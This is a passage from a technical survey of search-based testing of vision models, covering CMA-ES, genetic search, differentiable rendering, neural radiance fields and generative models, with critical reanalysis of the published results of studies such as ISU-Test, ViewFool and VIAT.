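CMA-ES works well when the parameters are continuous and each render takes little enough compute to produce large batches. It uses only the ranking of the losses, so an uneven loss scale doesn't affect it, but a pass-or-fail score leaves most of the batch tied. It doesn't suit categorical parameters, such as car model, because their values can't be averaged. The covariance matrix has 55 separate entries for ten parameters and 1,953 for 62, so estimating the full matrix takes many more renders when there are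 many parameters.

### Failures inside the training distribution

When a search finds that a network misclassifies an upside-down school bus, the cause may simply be that the network never saw an upside-down bus in training. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) test this explanation in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* by training the networks themselves, so that they know exactly which settings the training data covered.

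They rendered about half a million images of ShapeNet objects in 11 categories. They drew the camera and light settings from fixed distributions over broad ranges, and gave every object the same plain material and background. Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a new image that the network classifies correctly. It then uses CMA-ES to change either the camera or the lights within the training distribution, and stops at the first error or after 15 iterations.

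The table gives each network's ordinary accuracy, the share of starting images from which the search found an error, and the average change the search needed, as a percentage of the parameter range.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Errors found, camera (%) | Change, camera (%) | Errors found, light (%) | Change, light (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75 | 71 | 1.83 | 42 | 6.52 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 1.79 | 36 | 5.36 |
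| Anti-Aliased | 82 | 45 | 2.32 | 40 | 7.03 |
| Truly Shift Invariant | 80 | 53 | 2.22 | 25 | 6.72 |
| ViT | 58 | 85 | 1.34 | 65 | 4.63 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 1.27 | 51 | 4.54 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 1.22 | 55 | 4.49 |

The training images came from the same ranges as the images the networks got wrong, and the networks failed at camera settings only 1 to 2% away from ones they had handled correctly. Unfamiliar data therefore doesn't explain these errors, and adding more unusual views to the training set would not obviously help.

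However, a setting can be inside the training ranges and still far from every training image. Each object had 1,000 images, spread over a space of 21 to 54 parameters depending on the number of lights, so the networks may have had too few examples nearby.

A toy experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Madan and colleagues trained networks to distinguish lists of numbers between −10 and 10 from lists of numbers between 20 and 40. The networks classified over 99% of random test lists correctly, but unless the training set was very large, CMA-Search found errors inside the training distribution from nearly every starting point. Increasing the length of the lists from 20 numbers to 100 raised the amount of training data needed almost a hundredfold. The errors lay near the boundary of a class, where random training lists almost never fall.

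The object networks were also not very accurate on random images. ResNet18 got a quarter of them wrong, so some errors were expected. Their closeness to correctly classified images is more surprising. The success rates for camera changes closely follow each network's ordinary accuracy. The three transformers (ViT and the two versions of DeiT) were the least accurate networks and the easiest to fool, so the table is weak evidence that transformers are less robust than other networks of similar accuracy. Random changes of the same size would have been a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report them for images.

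Madan and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the camera and light settings of misclassified images, so an engineer could know every parameter of one of these images and still not know which views to photograph.

### Genetic search

A genetic search treats each scene as a list of features and works on a population of scenes:

1. Create random scenes and score the tested model on each.
2. Select parents, favouring scenes on which the model did badly.
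3. Cross over pairs of parents by swapping some of their features.
4. Mutate the new scenes by changing single features, such as the seat belt from on to off.
5. Repair impossible scenes, score the new ones, and keep the best of the old and new scenes for the next round.

Genetic search suits parameters that are categories or yes-or-no choices, because it doesn't need to measure the distance between values or average them. Crossover helps most when separate features each make the task harder. For example, it can combine a scene with a barely visible seat belt and another with a half-hidden child seat into a scene with both. Genetic search needs many tests, though, and doesn't estimate uncertainty about unexplored scenes.

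*Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) applied genetic search to an industrial network that locates 27 points on a driver's face. The search changed the head's roll, pitch and yaw by up to 30 degrees and chose among ten face models. It treated each point as a separate objective, because the average error can be low while one important point is badly wrong. On ordinary test images the network's average error was 0.018, below the 0.05 that the manufacturer considers critical.

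Over 20 two-hour runs, the genetic searches found images with a critical error for more than 93% of the points on average, compared with 41% for random search. But random search kept only its best batch of 27 images, whereas the genetic searches archived the best image for each point over the whole run. With the same archive, random search would probably have done better than 41%.

Ul Haq and colleagues also say that many of these errors are unavoidable because, for instance, a shadow may hide a point. They therefore use the percentages to compare searches, not to judge the network.

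### ISU-Test: searching car interiors

Sorokin and Friedl's system, ISU-Test, uses a genetic search to test vision-language models on rendered car interiors. The models either answer fixed questions about the scene or caption it. The study covers GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the small open model MoonDream2 and two BMW prototypes, ISU and ISU-Flash.

| Part of the scene | Features |
|---|---|
| Driver | gender, happy or serious expression, phone position (11 options), weight and height (4 levels each), seat belt, T-shirt colour |
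| Child | child seat present, child present, seat facing forwards or backwards |
| Light | car lights on or off, outside light at three levels |
| Objects | suitcase (present, angle, position, colour), phone, cola bottle, cola can |

These options give about 8.7 million combinations, not counting the suitcase's angle, although constraints rule out many. For example, a suitcase can't have a colour if there is no suitcase, and a suitcase and a child can't occupy the same place. Since crossover can create such conflicts, the program reapplies the constraints afterwards. It also replaces any duplicate scene with a new random one. To handle different kinds of feature, the program maps all values to numbers between 0 and 1, a technique from *STELLAR* (2026), an earlier framework for testing language-model applications.

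For fixed questions, the score is the total weight of the features that the model gets right:

$$S=\sum_i w_i\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The published formula also divides by the number of features, but the weights already sum to 1, so the reported scores evidently leave that out.) Gender, expression, cola bottle and cola can have a weight of 0.05 each. The other eight features have a weight of 0.10 each: the driver's phone, the seat belt, a phone on the passenger seat, the suitcase's presence and location, and the presence of the child seat, its orientation and the presence of a child.

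Suppose a model gets everything right except the seat belt and the presence of the child seat. Its score is

$$1.0-0.10-0.10=0.8.$$

A model that gets gender, expression, bottle and can wrong also scores 0.8, although those errors matter much less for safety. A model that misses only the seat belt scores 0.9, which passes at a threshold of 0.8. A model that overlooks the child seat will probably get its orientation wrong too, so a single oversight can lower the score by 0.2 or more.

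The search minimises this score and maximises a diversity score, which measures how much a scene differs from earlier ones. Each categorical feature that differs adds 1, and each continuous feature adds its difference divided by its range. Suitcase angles run from 20 to 140 degrees, so two scenes are 1.25 apart if they differ only in the seat belt and in the suitcase's angle, by 30 degrees.

### How the oracle changes the apparent gain

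Sorokin and Friedl compare the search with random scene generation at several failure thresholds. The strict oracle counts any wrong answer as a failure. These are the failure rates for fixed questions, in per cent:

| Threshold | GPT-5-Chat, search | GPT-5-Chat, random | Ratio | Gemini-2.5-Flash, search | Gemini-2.5-Flash, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 88.2 | 71.7 | 1.2 | 60.0 | 38.2 | 1.6 |
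| 0.9 | 46.5 | 18.7 | 2.5 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 | – | 1.7 | 0.0 | – |

The headline result of "up to 10×" comes from Gemini at the 0.8 threshold. Under the strict oracle, GPT-5-Chat already failed on 71.7% of random scenes, so even a 100% failure rate would have given a ratio of only 1.4. As the oracle becomes more lenient, failures on random scenes become rare and the ratio grows.

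The gap in percentage points follows a different pattern. For GPT-5-Chat it is 16.5 points under the strict oracle, 27.8 at 0.9 and 8.7 at 0.8. The ratio makes the search look best at 0.8 and worst under the strict oracle, although the runs are the same.

The lenient thresholds filter out some trivial errors. GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake was calling a happy driver serious, which lowers the score by only 0.05 but is enough to fail the strict oracle. This mistake may be partly due to how clearly the renderer draws a smile. The paper is unclear, however, about scores that fall exactly on a threshold. Its general rule counts a score at or below the threshold as a failure, while the strict oracle counts only scores below 1.0. The seat-belt example, which scores 0.8, therefore fails at the 0.8 threshold under the general rule but passes if only scores below the threshold fail.

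The tested system's output is also partly random. Repeated runs on the same image were more than 90% consistent, and Sorokin and Friedl decided that the search needed no correction for this randomness. But a search that keeps the lowest-scoring scenes will also keep some that scored low only by chance. Running each failing scene a few more times would show how many of the failures persist.

### Why captions are harder to judge

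An image can have many good captions, unlike a seat-belt question, which has one right answer. ISU-Test therefore makes a reference caption by filling in a template from the scene's parameters, then measures how similar the model's caption is to it. The paper describes the oracle in one place as failing a caption when four similarity measures are all below their thresholds, and in another as using one measure with a threshold of 0.65.

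A caption with low similarity can still be correct. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, every caption failed under both methods, which the researchers attribute to differences in wording. They say that one failing caption, with a similarity of 0.56, leaves out the driver's gender and seat-belt status, but the caption does describe the driver as buckled in.

Small changes to the 0.65 threshold could also change the failure rate a great deal. In the search on GPT-5-Chat, 36.3% of captions failed at 0.6 and 88.0% at 0.7. The paper overstates the search's advantage over random scenes. It reports higher failure rates for the search in 11 of 12 captioning comparisons, but its table shows this in only nine. Of the other three, all for MoonDream2, one is a tie and two slightly favour random generation.

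A better oracle would extract each claim from the caption and check it against the scene's parameters. A tester would still have to decide whether an omission counts as an error.

### Whether the extra failures are different

For fixed questions, ISU-Test and random generation had almost the same cluster coverage. Both reached 100% for the three general-purpose models, and the largest difference for the BMW prototypes was about two percentage points. The failures ISU-Test found were spread more evenly than those from random generation for GPT-5-Chat, but hardly more evenly for the prototypes.

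The 3.6-fold gain in coverage is from captioning, where the search covered 86.4% of Gemini's failure clusters and random generation covered 23.7%. Some of that gain is probably because the search found more failures, since a method that finds only a few can't reach many clusters.

The study doesn't run the search without its diversity objective, so the objective's contribution is unknown. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) makes that comparison for text-based systems. Adding diversity left failure rates about the same and generally produced more varied failures. That is encouraging for ISU-Test, although the results may differ for car interiors.

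Having two objectives does not guarantee good coverage. Many such searches use Pareto ranking, which prefers scenes that no other scene beats on one objective without being worse on the other. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) ask whether these searches cover the whole failure-inducing area in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*

### Comparing baselines and budgets

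| Study | Search | Parameters searched | Budget | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* | Bayesian | 6 | 800 samples | Random, same number of samples |
| Shu and colleagues | Bayesian and reinforcement learning | 9 | 500 steps, possibly with 32 renders each for reinforcement learning | Average score before the search |
| Madan and colleagues | CMA-ES | 10 for the camera, 11 per light | 15 iterations per starting image | None for images |
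| Ul Haq and colleagues | Genetic | 4 | Two hours, about 1,200 images at 6 seconds each | Random, same time, best batch only |
| Sorokin and Friedl | Genetic | 19 | Not stated; about 490 to 610 tests per system for fixed questions, excluding MoonDream2 | Random, slightly fewer tests |

Only the face-detector study compares methods using exactly the same number of samples. For fixed questions, ISU-Test ran 3 to 8% more tests than random generation on the four larger systems, too few to explain a tenfold difference in failure rate. For captions on GPT-5-Chat, it ran about 45% more (180 compared with 124). A genetic search improves over successive rounds, so the extra tests could raise its failure rate as well as its number of failures.

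In the two studies with the most comparable baselines, directed search helped most on good models and under demanding definitions of failure. For the face detectors, the search found 44% more failures overall but over 500% more on the detector that missed the fewest faces. In ISU-Test, the largest ratios appear at thresholds where random scenes rarely fail. In these cases, random sampling finds too few failures to measure the ratio precisely. For BMW's ISU prototype at the 0.7 threshold, the failure rates were 5.0% for the search and 0.2% for random sampling, a ratio of 25 based on about one random failure per run.

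None of these studies runs Bayesian optimisation, CMA-ES and genetic search on the same task. *TESTNAV* comes closest to a controlled comparison of search rules. It tests random, greedy, genetic and Pareto-guided searches on one finite set of configurations, and gives the last two the same population size, crossover and mutation. The Pareto-guided search found the complete reference set up to 2.15 times earlier than the baselines that also found all of it. But it had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations to do so, and a tester who can run that many may prefer to run all of them.

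## Following gradients through a renderer

The searches described so far get one score from each render, so they need many renders to find which parameters matter. If the tester has the model's weights and the renderer is differentiable, meaning that it can compute how each pixel responds to each parameter, the tester can use a single render to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the score.

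### From the loss back to the lamp

Let $I_p$ be the value of pixel $p$ and $\rho_j$ one of the scene parameters. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho_j}=\sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_p}\,\frac{\partial I_p}{\partial \rho_j}.$$

The first factor is how the loss responds to the pixel. Backpropagation, the method developers use to train networks, computes it, but here the weights stay fixed. A pixel-level attack needs only this factor. The second factor is how the pixel responds to the parameter, which must be computed through the renderer.

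In a made-up example, an image has only two pixels, and turning the lamp up by one unit brightens the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. The loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 1 per unit in the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to the lamp setting is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a brighter lamp makes the model do worse. The search turns the lamp up a little, renders the image again and repeats the calculation.

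The chain can have more links. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* finds misleading shapes by moving the corners of an object's triangles. Moving a corner tilts the triangle, and the tilt changes how brightly the light falls on it. If $V$ stands for the corners and $N$ for the directions in which the triangles face, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial N}\,\frac{\partial N}{\partial V}.$$

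### Why object edges break the chain

Most fast renderers use rasterisation. For each pixel, the program finds the triangle that covers the pixel's centre and uses that triangle's colour. Suppose a yellow bus stands in front of a grey wall. The bus's right-hand edge is at x = 3.4, and the nearest pixel centre to the right is at x = 3.5, so that pixel is grey. If the bus moves right by 0.05, the pixel is still grey. If it moves by 0.2, the pixel is yellow. The colour is constant on both sides of the jump, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule therefore gives a zero gradient for the position of the bus's outline, even though moving the outline can change the loss.

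Developers of differentiable renderers have dealt with this in several ways. Alcorn and colleagues used a renderer by Kato and colleagues that replaces the jump with a gradual, linear change of colour, which gives a useful but approximate derivative at edges. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* ignores changes in which surface is visible, on the grounds that they don't matter for infinitesimal movements. With matte surfaces and distant lights, that allows exact formulas for lighting and for the shading of slightly deformed shapes. It doesn't work for pose, because turning an object hides some surfaces and reveals others. Another option is to train a neural network to imitate a renderer and differentiate the network, but the network picks up the biases of its training images.

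### Finite differences

The alternative is to leave the renderer alone and measure the slope. The tester nudges one parameter up and down by half a small step $h$, renders both versions and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\rho_j}\approx\frac{L(\rho+\tfrac{h}{2}e_j)-L(\rho-\tfrac{h}{2}e_j)}{h},$$

where $e_j$ changes only parameter $j$. This is called a central difference, and it takes two renders per parameter. Alcorn and colleagues adjusted nine numbers: three for position, plus the sine and cosine of each of three rotation angles, which avoids a false jump between 359 and 0 degrees. Each step therefore took 18 renders.

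The number of renders per step is twice the number of parameters. Ruiz and colleagues' 62 face parameters would require 124 renders, and the 147 lighting coefficients in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* would require 294. The shapes in that paper have more than 10,000 corners with three coordinates each, which would require over 60,000. A differentiable renderer needs one render and one backward pass in each case.

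The estimate also depends on the step size. In the bus example, the pixel changes colour with a half-step of 0.2 but not with one of 0.05. A real outline crosses many pixels, so some will usually change, but a very small step can still make the estimate noisy.

Like the black-box searches, finite differences work on a commercial service, such as a vision-language model, provided it returns a score and not just an answer.

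### Familiar objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues mainly tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that was 77.45% accurate on real photographs. Their 30 objects were 20 vehicles and 10 other things that might appear near a road, such as a traffic light or a street sign. They first rendered each object from 36 common views, turning it through a full circle at three distances. The network classified 83.23% of these views correctly, so it could recognise the renders.

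They then sampled three million poses per object, a million under each of three lighting levels, with rotation and position drawn uniformly. For the median object, the network classified 3.09% of these poses correctly. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. The paper's headline claim, that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space, is based on the median. The mean accuracy over the 30 objects is about 7%.

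Neither figure estimates how often a car's camera would fail, because uniform sampling gives an upside-down bus as much weight as an upright one. It also includes many objects that look tiny. The common views were 4 to 8 units from the camera, but the random positions extended to at least 28 units, where an object looks at most a seventh as wide as it does at 4 units. Other objects were so close that much of them lay outside the frame. People would struggle with some of these images, and the study has no human baseline for the sampled poses.

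Small size and cropping can't fully explain the errors, though. Alcorn and colleagues repeated the sampling with three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side, and the network was wrong on only 4 to 5% of the images. The range of positions was the same, so the much higher error rates for vehicles probably have a lot to do with rotation. Soccer balls may also be unusually easy to recognise, since error rates were 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, although the wrong answers were often reasonable, such as "golf ball".

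To see how fragile the correct answers were, the researchers took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and replaced one setting at a time with 100 random values.

| Setting | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up-down position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area in the image |
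| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The smallest changes in the table are medians, so for about half the objects a smaller change was typically enough. But the starting poses were chosen at random from those the model classified correctly, and many were probably already close to a pose it would get wrong. The model may well still recognize a bus in an ordinary side view after more than eight degrees of pitch.

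### When a high transfer rate means little

Alcorn and colleagues next gave other models the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These figures are not strong evidence of a shared weakness, because the paper also reports that AlexNet gets 99.67% of random poses of these objects wrong. Choosing poses that fooled Inception-v3 therefore made almost no difference to AlexNet's error rate. The share of identical wrong labels is more informative. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong answer as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, far more than chance would produce among 1,000 classes.

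The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, has a better baseline. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and confidently. Both figures cover the 13 objects that both models had categories for.

### Gradients against random search

The study also compared three ways of finding a pose that produces a *particular* wrong label. For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. Every method started from the best pose in a preliminary random search and had 100 iterations.

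| Method | Median hit rate | Median confidence in the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The differentiable renderer did worst of the three methods, although it is the only one that computes gradients directly. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients surprisingly noisy. They warn that its result is not directly comparable with the other two, because those methods used a different renderer with different camera and lighting settings. But in separate trials with the differentiable renderer alone, they again found finite differences more stable and effective.

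Equal iterations also don't mean equal work. A finite-difference step takes 18 renders, whereas a step of random search apparently takes one. If the random draws are independent, three times as many would raise a 78% hit rate to about 99%, since

$$1-0.22^3\approx 0.99.$$

Random search might therefore have beaten finite differences with the same number of renders. This is plausible because the loss is very uneven and there are only six degrees of freedom. Following a gradient may lead to a low peak nearby, while random draws can land anywhere.

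### Small changes to light, material and shape

A different question is whether *small* physical changes can fool a network. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, started from 233 ShapeNet renders that both tested networks had classified correctly. They used a neural network as a differentiable renderer and limited how far any colour value in the image could change, to 18 on what is evidently the usual scale of 0 to 255. These are the shares of images for which they found an error, in per cent:

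| What could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pixels | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Surface directions | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 14.2 |
| Material | 18.9 | 3.4 |
| Surface directions, lighting and material | 94.4 | 94.9 |

The renderer stores a surface direction for every pixel, so an attack on surface directions can adjust almost as many separate local details as a pixel attack can. Its high success rate is therefore weaker evidence that physical changes fool the model than it seems. Lighting and material affect the whole object, and a tester could explain what a change in them means, but they were much harder to exploit.

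Zeng and colleagues then switched to Blender, an ordinary 3D program, and estimated gradients by finite differences. The search adjusted 14 parameters covering light, rotation, position and colour, and penalised visible changes. It found errors for only 14 of 102 images on AlexNet and 6 on ResNet-34, while changing pixels directly caused errors on 99 and 102, respectively. The Blender search's low counts are consistent with Alcorn and colleagues' results, because a search that must keep the picture looking almost the same can't make changes as large as turning a bus over.

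In one successful case, two parameters interacted in a way that single-parameter sweeps miss. Rotating the object had little effect on its own, but adding the rotation to a colour change lowered the network's confidence by a further 26%.

The study also tested a model that answers questions about rendered scenes of simple shapes, an early relative of today's vision-language models. With Blender, the search made the model answer incorrectly for 22 of 100 scenes, often by changing the colour of the object the question was about. Such a change could make the original answer false, but Zeng and colleagues inspected the images and concluded that the changes were too small to do so.

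*Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* shows that exact gradients are most useful when there are many parameters to search. With 147 lighting coefficients or tens of thousands of corner coordinates, it usually found an error in fewer than ten iterations, which took a few seconds. However, a single lighting coefficient or corner coordinate means little to a person. When the researchers restricted the light to a three-parameter model of natural sky, errors still existed but were harder to find.

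Lighting found this way can also cause failures from viewpoints that the search didn't use. When the search used five views of an object, the resulting lighting fooled the network on 64.2% of new views, compared with 3.6% for altered shapes. Bad lighting is therefore more likely than a slightly dented surface to cause errors as a camera moves.

### Searching viewpoints in a neural radiance field

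Both Alcorn's and Zeng's teams needed ready-made 3D models. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, build their own from about 100 images of an object, using a neural radiance field. This is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$. To colour a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours of sample points along it:

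$$\hat C=\sum_i T_i\,(1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i})\,c_i,\qquad T_i=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j\Big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gap between neighbouring points and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past the points in front. Density can vary smoothly, so surfaces have no hard edges and the whole calculation is differentiable.

In ViewFool, a 400 by 400 image with 128 points per ray has about 20 million points, and backpropagating through all of them would have taken more than 300 GB of graphics memory. ViewFool therefore avoids differentiating the renderer and uses the same kind of gradient estimate as Ruiz and colleagues' learned face search.

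Unlike the face search, ViewFool also adjusts the width of the bell curve. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}[L(v)]+\lambda H(p),$$

where $v$ is a viewpoint with six parameters and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the curve $p$, which is larger when the curve is wider. The extra term rewards the search for finding a broad region of bad viewpoints instead of a single point. For ResNet-50 and 100 synthetic objects, it had this effect:

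| $\lambda$ | Errors on viewpoints drawn from the curve | Standard deviation of yaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 4.6° |
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 21.6° |
| 1 | 77.0% | 23.9° |

A value of 0.01 makes the region nearly five times as wide in yaw, with a loss of only three percentage points. The wider region helps someone who has to photograph the object, since nobody can place a camera at an exact angle.

A single random viewpoint caused an error 54.0% of the time. ViewFool used 50 samples in each of 100 iterations, or 5,000 renders per object, and the worst of 5,000 random views would fool the network on nearly every object. ViewFool's contribution is to find a region of views that fool the network, rather than just one. The 54% rate is well below the 97% in Alcorn and colleagues' study, probably in part because ViewFool kept the camera fairly close to the object and mostly above it.

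Dong and colleagues also photographed eight physical objects with a phone, searched the resulting radiance fields for a viewpoint, and filmed each object from around that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81 to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects and none for the eighth, an orange. Frames from one short video are nearly identical, so the result amounts to seven successes out of eight, which is encouraging but a small sample.

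The viewpoints seem to transfer better than one can conclude from Alcorn's baseline. Those found against ResNet-50 fooled the transformer Swin-B 59.6% of the time. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later tested random viewpoints, which fooled Swin-B only 19.9% of the time. The gap is large, although the two tests may have used different objects. The search made little difference for the convolutional network EfficientNet-B0, which was fooled 82.6% of the time by the viewpoints found against ResNet-50 and 79.2% of the time by random ones.

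Dong and colleagues turned the failures they found into ImageNet-V, a fixed test set of 10,000 renders. Of 40 classifiers, most got 70 to 80% right on ordinary views, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The set isn't a neutral way to rank the classifiers, because the search targeted ResNet-50.

### Adding gradients to a game engine

Engines such as Unreal Engine produce realistic streets and weather, but they don't compute gradients. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) uses Unreal Engine to capture the scene and a differentiable renderer, running in a second process, to compute the gradients. The search changes the pattern painted on an object to try to make an object detector miss it. The researchers test the pattern in nine weather conditions and along five camera paths.

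Phute and colleagues studied painted patterns, which aren't interpretable parameters, but they also found failures that didn't need a pattern or a gradient. They ran 100 of 5,400 possible combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimiser, and in 14 of the 100 the detector missed the object even without the pattern. An attacker would have to leave those 14 out of the success rate, but they are the interesting cases for someone looking for natural failures. The team also retested three published attack patterns and found that all three became less effective when the weather and camera path varied.

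### Retraining on the failures

An obvious use for a list of failures is to add them to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues did this with AlexNet, adding 1,300 misclassified renders of each of the 30 objects to ImageNet's photographs. They then tested the network on new random poses of the same objects and of seven held-out objects from the same classes. These are the median error rates, in per cent:

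| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 known objects | 99.67 | 6.7 |
| The 7 held-out objects | 99.81 | 89.2 |

The network had learnt to recognise one particular school bus from any angle, but not school buses in general. With only one object per class, it could rely on details such as a colour or a decal. Alcorn and colleagues also suspected that it used the plain grey background to tell renders from photographs. They expected more objects to help, but no suitable collection existed.

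Ruan and colleagues later built one, with 1,000 objects in 100 classes, and used nine objects per class for training and one for testing. Their method, VIAT, alternates between searching for bad viewpoints and training on them. The search resembles ViewFool but uses a mixture of 15 bell curves, so that it can follow several separate failure regions at once. These are the accuracies on bad viewpoints of the held-out objects, in per cent:

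| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Plus random viewpoints | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| Plus searched viewpoints (VIAT) | 59.6 | 83.1 |

This partly contradicts the earlier result, since training on some objects clearly helped with others. The larger number of objects is a likely reason, but VIAT also used a narrower range of viewpoints and kept the existing classes, whereas Alcorn and colleagues added 30 new ones. Random viewpoints alone account for about half of ResNet-50's improvement and 70% of ViT's, so a tester who can't run the search can still get much of the benefit.

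The gains shrink as the test images differ more from the training collection. On ImageNet-V, which has renders of other objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. On frames from real videos of five kinds of object, the improvement ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. None of the real images came from a search for the worst view, so there was less room to improve, but VIAT probably also taught the network something about how the training renders look.

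The same caution applies to VIAT's most impressive comparison. A ViT trained with VIAT scored 75.5% on a new benchmark, ImageNet-V+, while the best of 40 other models scored 29.4%. But the benchmark's 1,000 objects, from 100 classes, appear to be the same ones as in the VIAT collection. If so, the ViT had trained on nine tenths of them. An extended version of the study, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds a method that certifies a range of viewpoint changes within which the prediction stays the same.

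Because retraining on photographs taken under controlled lighting would be expensive, *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* added 100 rendered images to a small classifier's training set, then tested the classifier on 500 laboratory photographs of oranges under projected light. Accuracy was 4.6% without the renders, 40.4% with randomly lit renders and 65.8% with renders whose lighting came from the search. This is better evidence of a benefit on real images than VIAT's, and it shows that the search helped more than random variation did. However, the test covered only one kind of object, and the starting accuracy was so low that almost any relevant training image might have helped.

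A low error rate on the failures that a search found, or on new views of the same objects, is therefore weak evidence that retraining has fixed the underlying problem. The tester needs to run a new search against the retrained model, with the same budget, on objects from a different source that were not used in training.

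## Image generators used as simulators

A graphics engine can only show objects that someone has modelled in 3D. Alcorn and colleagues had just 30 such objects, and Ruan and colleagues had to build their own collection. An image generator is a neural network trained on a large collection of pictures to produce new ones. A tester can use it to produce a picture of a schnauzer or a dust storm without a 3D model of either.

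The two relevant designs are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. In a GAN, one network makes images and a second classifies them as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, usually guided by a text prompt.

### Three ways to steer a generator

The most basic control is the latent vector, which isn't interpretable because its random numbers have no stated meaning.

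A class condition is an extra input that names a category, such as "woman". The generator learns these categories from labelled training images. Anyone can understand the input, but its only possible values are the labels given to these images. Everything else about the face still comes from the latent vector.

Text instructions are readable and can describe almost anything, but they give much less precise control than an angle in degrees. Given a yaw of 60 degrees, an engine produces exactly that rotation, while a generator given "head turned to the side" produces something like the training pictures with similar captions, where the angle might be 40 degrees or 90. Writing "60 degrees" probably helps little, because captions rarely mention angles. The same words also produce a different picture for each random starting point, and the rest of the scene may not stay the same.

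A text instruction therefore describes a whole family of images, and a failure is best expressed as a rate over that family. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, look for descriptions that make errors more common. If $y$ is the class and $t$ the added description, they want

$$P(f(x)\neq y\mid t,y)>P(f(x)\neq y\mid y).$$

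### Faces from a named group

*Identifying Bias in AI using Simulation* used a graphics engine, but detailed 3D heads take a lot of time and money to make. *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore uses a GAN. McDuff, Ma and colleagues trained it on 20,000 photographs, 2,500 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The generator takes a code for one of these eight combinations and 100 random numbers, and returns a small face image.

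They tested face and gender detection services from IBM and SightEngine, using Bayesian optimisation to maximise

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_c+\alpha\min_i\|\theta-\Theta_i\|,$$

where $L_c$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $\theta$ is the code, and the last term is the distance to the nearest example already found. IBM's service missed 16.9% of Black faces and 4.0% of Northeast Asian faces. It got the gender wrong for 20.0% of Northeast Asian faces and 9.0% of Black ones. SightEngine's missed almost no faces and got the gender wrong for 2.8%.

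McDuff and colleagues report that the search found almost 50% more failures than random sampling. The comparison used $\alpha=1$, which gives failures no weight in the published formula, so either the paper swaps the two weights or the gain came entirely from spreading out the samples. The code also has only eight possible values, so the search can reveal little more than which group has the most failures. The researchers had to look at the images to suggest that fringes and make-up on men might explain some of the gender errors.

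A GAN can also produce a male face when the intended gender is female. McDuff and colleagues had five people label the gender in each of 400 generated faces, and the majority disagreed with the intended gender for seven of them (1.75%). This rate is small compared with IBM's overall gender error rate of 8.3%, but it could account for more than half of SightEngine's 2.8%. The labellers didn't judge race, so the study has no human check on the condition that matters most to its conclusions.

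### Letting captions suggest the cause

Wiles and colleagues used Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model, to test a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. The tester doesn't need to guess the cause of failure in advance, because a captioning model proposes it:

1. Generate many images of one class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
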